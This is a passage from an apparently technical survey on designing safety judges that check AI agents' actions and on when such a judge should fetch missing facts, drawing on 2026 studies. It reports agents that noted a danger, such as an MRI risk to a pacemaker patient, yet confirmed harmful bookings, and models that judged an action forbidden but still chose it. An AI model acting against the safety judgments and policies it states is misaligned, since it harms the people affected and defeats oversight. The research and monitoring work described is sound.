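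These results describe what happens as the number of facts grows, but a judge ruling on a shell command may have only four or five sources. If there are n yes-or-no facts and a fetch reveals each one exactly, every fact is unknown, true or false, so there are 3ⁿ possible states of knowledge. A computer can find the best plan by working backwards through the 81 states for four facts or the 59,049 for ten, but twenty facts give about 3.5 billion. For most commands, estimating how the facts depend on one another would be harder than computing the plan.

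The one-step rule has a guarantee when each new observation adds less the more the judge already knows. Choosing the best observation each time then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result for the same number of observations. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives algorithms that come arbitrarily close to this figure, including when some observations use more resources than others and the total is limited.

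The value of information does not always diminish in this way. Krause and Guestrin's counterexample has two observations, each correct three times in four. A correct classification gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to classify gains nothing. One observation is worth 0 points, but two are worth 6/16, because classifying has a positive expected gain only when two observations agree. According to *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016), a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly when tests complement each other like this.

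### Practical compromises

A judge can look two steps ahead. For each possible first fetch, it calculates what the best second fetch would be worth after each result, and adds that to the value of the first. In the full-disk example, this finds the correct plan. It would fail if the deletion were harmful only when three independent facts held, each with probability one half, because the judge would still rule "allow" after confirming the first two.

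Heckerman and colleagues suggest testing bundles of facts. If no single fetch has a positive net value, the judge ranks the fetches by net value and calculates what the first two would be worth together, then the first three, and so on. If any bundle has a positive net value, the judge makes the first fetch and repeats the whole calculation. With ten possible fetches, there are only ten bundles to value. The method can miss a useful pair that is not at the top of the ranking. It also counts the time for the whole bundle in advance, so in the full-disk example the judge would start fetching only if each fetch took less than 1.25 minutes.

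*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) trains a model to make a similar comparison for agents that acquire tools one at a time in a fixed order. For past tasks where the researchers know which tools were necessary, the paper compares the payoff of stopping at each point with the payoff at the best later stopping point. The agent earns the reward only if it has every necessary tool, so the first tool may look worthless even when a later one completes the set. Including later stopping points in the comparison accounts for this. The model then learns to predict the result from information available during a task.

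Developers can store a whole plan for a class of commands, just as they can store a single verdict. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) constructs such plans offline. Its method allows facts to depend on one another and to take any amount of resources to fetch. But a plan that adapts to results can be very large. Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem*, contrast such plans with a fixed order of checks, which uses more resources on average but is compact and allows them to run in parallel.

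Parallel checks make sense when the main goal is to save time. In the full-disk example, making both fetches at once always uses two fetches instead of an average of 1.5. But if each fetch takes a minute, the judge waits one minute instead of an average of 1.5. Developers should run local lookups that use few resources in parallel, and keep adaptive ordering for fetches that use up something scarce, such as a person's attention.

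A fixed budget, for example three fetches or ten seconds per action, is the easiest limit to implement, but it includes no rule for stopping sooner. If one source is down, the judge may spend the entire budget on it.

### Agents that keep querying a failed source

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents give up on a source that returns nothing useful. The agents searched a small collection of paragraphs to answer questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires two facts, and had eight actions per question. The researchers made the source fail by having it return paragraphs belonging to other questions. In some runs it failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right.

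After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the result was useful, so the agent itself never saw the question. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and otherwise usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them on its own, though it was right on 114 when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

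An agent might also stop because time is running out. To separate the two causes, the researchers compared decisions at the same step. They took the probability that the agent answered when every result so far had seemed useless, and subtracted the probability that it answered when an earlier result had seemed useful. The difference should be positive if a run of useless results makes the agent stop, and zero if only the time left matters. The table gives this difference for four open-weight models.

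| Model | No help | Budget stated | Stopping rule in the prompt | Budget and price per call stated | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

When told their action budget, the three smaller models mostly answered on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to the failing source, but didn't answer more questions correctly. They also didn't stop in response to a running count of useless results.

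Under the enforced rule, the software allowed the agent only to answer after five useless results in a row. The positive numbers in the last column follow from that design, so the effect on correct answers is more informative. Success with a permanently failing source rose for every model. Averaged over all failure patterns, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four models in the table. But simply stating the budget did as well or better for several models, so the rule's main advantage is avoiding pointless calls.

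Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Even so, it ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Most of the other models are small, and newer ones may do better. These agents were also answering trivia and could fall back on memory, whereas a safety judge would use a default verdict.

Another test in the paper is closer to a judge's choice between sources. The researchers added a slower backup search that worked, and told the agents to consider it when the main search was not useful. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, down from 50% when the main search worked.

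A developer can calculate in advance how many useless results a judge should get before it stops querying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a log service is down, and that a working service gives a useful result 60% of the time. If a useful result is worth 3.91 minutes, as in the reset example, the first query is worth 2.11 minutes. After three useless results, the chance that the service is down is 63%, and another query is worth 0.86 minutes. After four, another query is worth 0.44 minutes. If each query takes half a minute, the judge should stop after the fourth useless result.

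The one-step rule works here because every failure makes the next query less valuable. But the right limit depends on how sources fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues chose a limit of five for sources that recovered within three failures. When a source recovered only after five failures, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were less successful with the rule than without it. A developer should set the limit from the service's own failure records and have software enforce it. At the limit, the software can try another source or have the judge rule on what it already has.

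## Whether language models can estimate the value of information and act on it

The rule for fetching depends on six numbers. The earlier examples used assumed values, but in practice a developer or the judge must estimate them, and the judge must then act on the estimates. Language models have trouble with both steps.

### Sources for the six numbers

| Number | Possible sources | Main difficulty |
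|---|---|---|
| p, the probability of harm | Incident records, labelled traffic, the judge's own stated probability | Harmful actions are rare, and some go unreported |
| L, the loss from a miss | Operator policy, incident records | The worst cases may not have happened yet |
| B, the loss from a false alarm | Logs of what agents and users do after a block | The logs leave out users who have switched the judge off |
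| s, the sensitivity of the fetch | Tests on actions known to be harmful | Real examples are few, and attackers invent new ones |
| q, the specificity of the fetch | Labelled traffic | The labeller may not know what the user wanted |
| c, the cost of the fetch | Measured delays and bills | Lost attention doesn't appear on a bill |

Because most actions are harmless, ordinary use quickly yields data on B, q and c. The other three numbers depend on harmful actions. A developer can estimate L with a rule like the one in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which scores an action from the tool's name and arguments. The rule is quick and consistent, but it would give the same L to a reset that destroys ten minutes of edits and one that destroys a week's work.

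Estimating a small p takes a lot of data. If a developer checks n past resets and finds no harmful ones, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The judge should allow a reset without looking only if p is below 0.3%, so the developer needs about 950 harmless examples to justify that. If allowing a harmful reset lost 50,000 minutes instead of 500, that threshold would be 100 times lower, and the developer would need about 95,000 examples.

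Developers can't ignore such small probabilities, because large-scale use can make rare events certain to happen eventually, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Running a model until a rare failure appears is very inefficient. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead keep shifting the sampling towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the failure. A developer might use this method to estimate how often an agent proposes a dangerous command, but not how often the command does harm, which depends on the users' files.

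### How accurate a judge's stated probabilities are

The judge can also state p itself. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the actions to which it gives a 2% probability of harm are harmful. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by their stated probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency of harm in each group, and average the gaps.

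*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this calibration error for models that screen prompts and responses for harmful content. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it ranged from 9.5 to 25.8 percentage points for six existing models and was 8.8 points for the paper's own model. None of these models was judging agent actions, and even for a judge of actions, a low average error wouldn't be enough. If 2% of resets were harmful, a judge that gave every reset a zero probability of harm would have a calibration error of only 2 points, yet it would allow every harmful reset. Developers should therefore check calibration near the judge's decision thresholds, which for the reset means below about 12%.

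Models can overestimate danger, and agents tend to overestimate their own success. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), three small judge models rated 32% to 55% of 194 responses as dangerous, compared with 15% for human annotators. The judges often counted a response as dangerous because it discussed a risk, even when it declined to give harmful advice. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents based on Gemini predicted success in 77% of tasks but achieved it in 22%. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its finished work tended to give the best calibration.

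*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. A separate judge has made no such choice and might do better, though these results don't test that. According to the same paper, stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but isn't reliable as a probability until developers recalibrate it.

Recalibration can help a lot. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. In *NEXUS* (2026), a small statistical model scores an agent's plan on nine features, such as whether it contains an irreversible step. Platt scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. But the benchmark has only 428 synthetic plans, and the test set of about 64 is far too small to check whether an estimate of 1% should have been 0.1%.

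Some systems skip the full calculation and seek a second opinion whenever the judge is unsure. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) defines confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, and sends cases below a confidence threshold to another judge. This method misses harmful cases that the first judge confidently passes. For the reset, the confidence threshold would need to be 99.7% to trigger a fetch at p = 0.3%. The system would then also fetch at every p up to 99.7%, even though blocking immediately is better when p is above 11.9%.

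### When a wrong estimate matters

A rough estimate of p is often good enough, because a one-minute fetch before the reset is the best choice at any p between 0.3% and 11.9%. The table shows what happens if the true probability is 2% but the judge estimates a different value.

| Judge's estimate of p | What the judge does | Expected loss | Extra loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Allows at once | 10 minutes | 8.01 minutes |
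| 0.5% | Fetches | 1.99 minutes | 0 |
| 10% | Fetches | 1.99 minutes | 0 |
| 20% | Blocks at once | 4.90 minutes | 2.91 minutes |

An estimate five times too high does no damage, but one 20 times too low loses eight minutes. Near the edges of the range, a small error can change what the judge does, but little is lost because the two options are almost equally good there. If the true p is 0.35% and the judge estimates 0.25%, it wrongly allows the reset at once and loses an average of 0.16 minutes. Errors are serious when the estimate falls outside the range but the true p is well inside it.

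DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a related result for a model that must act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. If the model's estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount, its effective threshold shifts by that amount, and its expected loss rises with the size of the bias. A bias of two percentage points matters little when the threshold is 50%, but for the reset it could turn an estimate of 2% into zero.

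### Very large or unknown losses

As L grows, both fetch thresholds shrink towards zero. The table keeps the reset's other numbers, including a sensitivity of 95%.

| Loss from a miss | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Best choice at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 minutes | 0.32% | 11.9% | Fetch |
| 5,000 minutes | 0.032% | 1.4% | Block at once |
| 50,000 minutes | 0.0032% | 0.14% | Block at once |

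The upper threshold stays roughly 40 times the lower one, so the judge can still tolerate a large relative error in p. But the probabilities it has to tell apart become much smaller and harder to estimate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for agents that rely on stored facts, in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* In their example, an agent with a 60-day-old shipping address should use it unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. If a check can err, the agent should decline without checking once the possible loss from acting wrongly is large enough. A check that never errs stays worthwhile however large that loss is, provided that the time or other resources it takes are worth less than the expected loss from declining needlessly, which is 4.9 minutes for the reset.

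If a miss lost 50,000 minutes, a free fetch would be useful at p = 2% only if its sensitivity were above about 99.6%. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test the fetch on about 680 harmful cases without a miss.

When nobody has said how large L is, a judge should notice that it can't complete the calculation, but small models seldom do. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models decisions in which a wrong action and a wrong failure to act led to different losses. In half the cases, they replaced the size of one or both losses with irrelevant text. When asked for a direct answer, the models that hadn't yet received the paper's training correctly identified which losses were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

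One might object that some harms shouldn't be weighed against benefits. The people whose medical records an agent leaks don't get the five minutes saved when a judge avoids a false alarm, and nobody asked them to accept the trade. On this view, the right policy is a fixed rule, such as never letting an agent send patient records outside the hospital.

The usual reply is that even a fixed rule implicitly puts a value on preventing harm. Suppose a company lets its agent send routine emails. About one in 100,000 will leak a customer's data, and blocking an email would waste 5 minutes. If the company is minimising its losses, it values preventing a leak at no more than about 500,000 minutes, or roughly four years of one person's work. A company that put no limit on this value would have to block every email with any chance of a leak.

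Models also make an implicit trade-off between making errors and bothering a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate their prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini started acting more often than not when that accuracy reached about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it reached about 91%. If they were minimising expected losses, GPT-5-mini treated an error as about twice as bad as bothering a person, and GPT-5-nano as about 11 times as bad. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change the relative weight given to errors about fivefold, perhaps without anyone noticing.

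The reply shows that we can describe the company's choice with a price. It doesn't show that the company had the right to make the trade, which is a question for laws, contracts and the people at risk. Wang and colleagues point out that the loss function determines whose losses count and how much, and recommend documenting and auditing it when people set it by hand. A fixed rule doesn't remove the need to look for facts. Before a judge can apply a ban on sending patient records outside the hospital, it has to know whether the file contains them and whether the address is outside the hospital.

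### SAFE, a test of the choice to look

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models look for safety evidence when looking is optional. In its benchmark, SAFE, a model plays a professional who is about to deploy an AI system, such as a clinical director deploying an emergency triage assistant. The model can inspect a safety report first or deploy without reading it. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. After inspecting the report, the model can halt, proceed or deploy with a partial fix.

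The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three probabilities that the report contains an issue, four levels of severity, five costs of inspection and three ways of presenting the evidence. Four of the costs are 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. The fifth is a mandatory review, triggered by requesting the report, that may end in cancellation. Each model went through every scenario five times. The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected the report when the prompt directly offered it.

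| Model | All runs | Negligible issue | High-severity issue | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity had a strong effect on every model whose inspection rate had room to change. Probability had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 21 percentage points. Deducting points for inspection also had a large effect. In a separate test on 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so lost them no points and created no obligations. A 60-point deduction lowered the rate to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had tended to skip inspection in them,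 so the exact rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

Tafveez doesn't give a benchmark for when inspection is worth the charge, but we can calculate one from the payoffs. Assume that any undiscovered issue makes the deployment fail. If the probability of an issue is p, deploying without inspecting earns an average of 100(1 − p) − 150p points. Inspecting, and halting if there is an issue, earns an average of 100(1 − p) points minus the charge. The model should therefore inspect when the charge is below 150p, which is 15 points when p is 10%, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%.

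By this standard, the model should pay two of the four numeric costs at 10% and all four at 70%, so its inspection rate should rise by 50 percentage points, far more than any model's did. Across all the scenarios with numeric costs, it should inspect in 75% to 83% of them, depending on how it breaks ties, which means Opus inspects too often and o3 too rarely.

However, that conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. The prompt describes a negligible issue as a documentation error with no functional impact, which is unlikely to make a deployment fail. If only medium and high-severity issues cause failures, the inspection rate should rise by 25 points instead of 50, and the right overall rate is between 38% and 54%. On this reading, o3's 48% is about right, and the other three models inspect too much. The comparison is rough, because the reported rates may include the fifth cost condition,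 and the models' choices may also reflect harm to patients that the points leave out. Still, the weak effect of probability isn't clear evidence of bad reasoning. Settling this would require the inspection rate for each combination of severity, probability and cost.

The models' explanations don't reliably show what drives their choices. Another model classified 92% to 100% of the explanations for inspecting as weighing expected value, but it gave that label to any explanation containing an explicit comparison. Tafveez then changed one feature at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped the report. Raising the probability to 70% led Sonnet to inspect in only 30% of these cases, though the higher probability appeared in at least 92% of its explanations. Replacing a vague collection of records with a named report changed 48% to 80% of the models' decisions, but the change appeared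 in only 20% to 68% of explanations. To learn what makes a judge look for missing facts, a developer should vary its inputs instead of reading its explanations.

The models don't seem to have been avoiding unwelcome news. They never described ignorance as an advantage when explaining why they skipped an inspection, and having to fix any problem they found usually deterred them from inspecting only when it came with a threat of delay or cancellation. They also mostly acted well on what they found, halting in 88% to 100% of cases where the finding was serious enough to require it.

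SAFE is a simplified test. The models learned from the prompt that evidence was available and how many points they would give up to see it, whereas a safety judge has to notice that a fact is missing. The models were also in charge of a deployment that would earn them points, and a judge has no such stake. They could not cancel the deployment without first looking at the evidence, but a judge can block immediately. If the models could also cancel without looking, the most they should give up for the evidence at a 70% probability would fall from 105 points to 30.

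### Judgments that do not govern actions

A model can estimate p correctly and still act against its estimate. Yamin and colleagues first asked their six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then added the costs of the two possible errors and asked for a decision. With direct prompting, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it stated in the same answer. Adding the costs also changed the stated probabilities, although the evidence was the same.

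*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found an even wider gap when it gave agents fabricated evidence about unpredictable events. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48, so checking a judge's probabilities would not reveal this failure.

The booking agents that Zhou and colleagues tested also confirmed bookings that they could identify as harmful. When the researchers asked whether to stop, models that reason before answering said yes for 90% to 97% of the harmful bookings. But in 81% to 87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs at its default setting, the agent wrote down the danger, for example that an MRI scan could harm a patient with a pacemaker, and then confirmed the booking.

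Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They presented the same situation in two ways, asking the model either to allow or block an action or to choose its next action. In 60 test cases, the action was possible but a stated policy forbade it. Qwen judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of these cases, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

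The models still had the relevant information. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity during judgments could also tell safe from unsafe cases better than chance using the model's activity while it chose an action. Chen and colleagues then found a change to the model's internal activity that reliably pushed its judgment towards "block", and applied that change while the model was choosing. It affected the choice only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally large change derived from the choice itself. They conclude that judging and acting depend on largely separate internal controls.

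The study measured the probability the models assigned to each action, not what agents did in real sessions, and larger models may differ. Still, the result supports keeping the judge separate from the agent. If software enforces the judge's verdict, a correct "block" stops the action whatever the agent prefers. Even an unenforced verdict helps if it is written into the agent's prompt, since all three models' preferences shifted strongly when the prompt contained a "block" from outside.

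Separation doesn't solve the same problem in a judge that can investigate, because the judge has to fetch the missing facts itself. It could recognise that it doesn't know whether Ben has uncommitted work and still rule without running `git status`. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

### Computing, training or requiring the fetch

A developer can have ordinary code, instead of the model, apply the rule for when to look for missing facts. The model may still supply some of the inputs, as in Dong and colleagues' procedure for choosing questions. The code applies the thresholds consistently, so the system's actions follow from the estimates, though the estimates can still be wrong.

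In that procedure the model re-estimates the probabilities instead of applying Bayes' rule, so its estimates may be inconsistent. For the reset, the two possible results leave p at 16.2% or 0.11%, which must average to the original 2% when weighted by how likely each result is. If the model estimated 1% after a report of no danger, the average would be 2.8%, and the code would wrongly calculate that the fetch was worthless, because both estimates would be high enough for the judge to block. Code can detect such inconsistencies without labelled data.

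Wang and colleagues' AMV-Guard finds the stored facts that an action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and checks a fact only if the result could change what happens next. Recalibration lowered the error in its estimates from 31.9 to 8.2 points. In a simulated set of everyday tasks, two-thirds of the proposed actions would have been harmful. AMV-Guard let none of these through and carried out every safe one, while spending 34% less on checks than a version that didn't adapt to results. In one configuration, it carried out only 17% of safe actions when it considered one check at a time, but all of them when it could also value two checks together.

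It performed worse in a second environment, where the researchers transferred only the core of the method. In that test, 15.8% of harmful actions got through, and tasks succeeded in 28% of runs, compared with 35.5% with no checks. Harmful proposals are also far rarer in ordinary coding than in either test, so p would be harder to estimate there.

If a developer has labelled cases but no reliable probabilities, code can set thresholds on uncertainty directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for judges that check whether an answer is correct. An uncertain judge searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. With high confidence, the method keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen limit. But that limit applies to all errors together, whereas a safety judge needs separate limits for misses and false alarms. The guarantee also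 holds only if future cases resemble the labelled ones, and attackers will try to make theirs different.

Training the model to make the decision is more flexible. It is often not enough to tell a model how bad an error is. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as passing the decision to a person, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%, though it reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length. After they trained it on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly in almost every case, including in a field it hadn't trained on. But each prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that number, the model made one up, and its accuracy fell to about 84%.

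Yamin and colleagues got better results from two trained models than from one. The first model checks whether a cost is missing, and the second decides the cases where no cost is missing. With five of the six base models, the pair was right in 88% to 99% of cases. A judge could likewise use one model to detect a missing fact, and code or another model to rule once the fact is available.

Training can also teach a model when to stop looking. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an untrained model spent 134 points inspecting all 14 options and finished with a net loss of 41 points. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, chose the same option and finished 66 points ahead. But none of this work trains a safety judge to fetch missing facts, and StepSafe's training ends when the judge asks a question. A trained judge could also learn habits that fail on new commands,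 and planted text might mislead it into skipping a necessary fetch.

The most reliable remedy is to require the fetch, as Claude Code does before a hard reset. The judge's estimate of p and its willingness to look then don't matter for that command. Checks can also prevent many more harmful actions than better estimates do. In *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026), giving agents calibrated confidence scores barely reduced harmful actions, such as recommending unsafe drug doses. Adding checks while the agent was running cut them to about 10% to 13% of their original number.

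The requirement has to be in software. SAFE suggests that telling a model it has a duty to act on what it finds is less dependable than a software requirement. When inspecting deducted 60 points, telling models this raised Opus's inspection rate from 72% to more than 90% and GPT-5.5's from 33% to about 50%, but made little difference to Sonnet and o3.

A required fetch suits quick lookups, such as the one before a hard reset. For checks that are slower or take up a user's attention, code should compute the rule from measured rates for each class of action. Unfamiliar commands have neither a stored check nor a measured rate, so the judge has to recognise for itself that a fact is missing. Of the three remedies, only training could teach it to do that.
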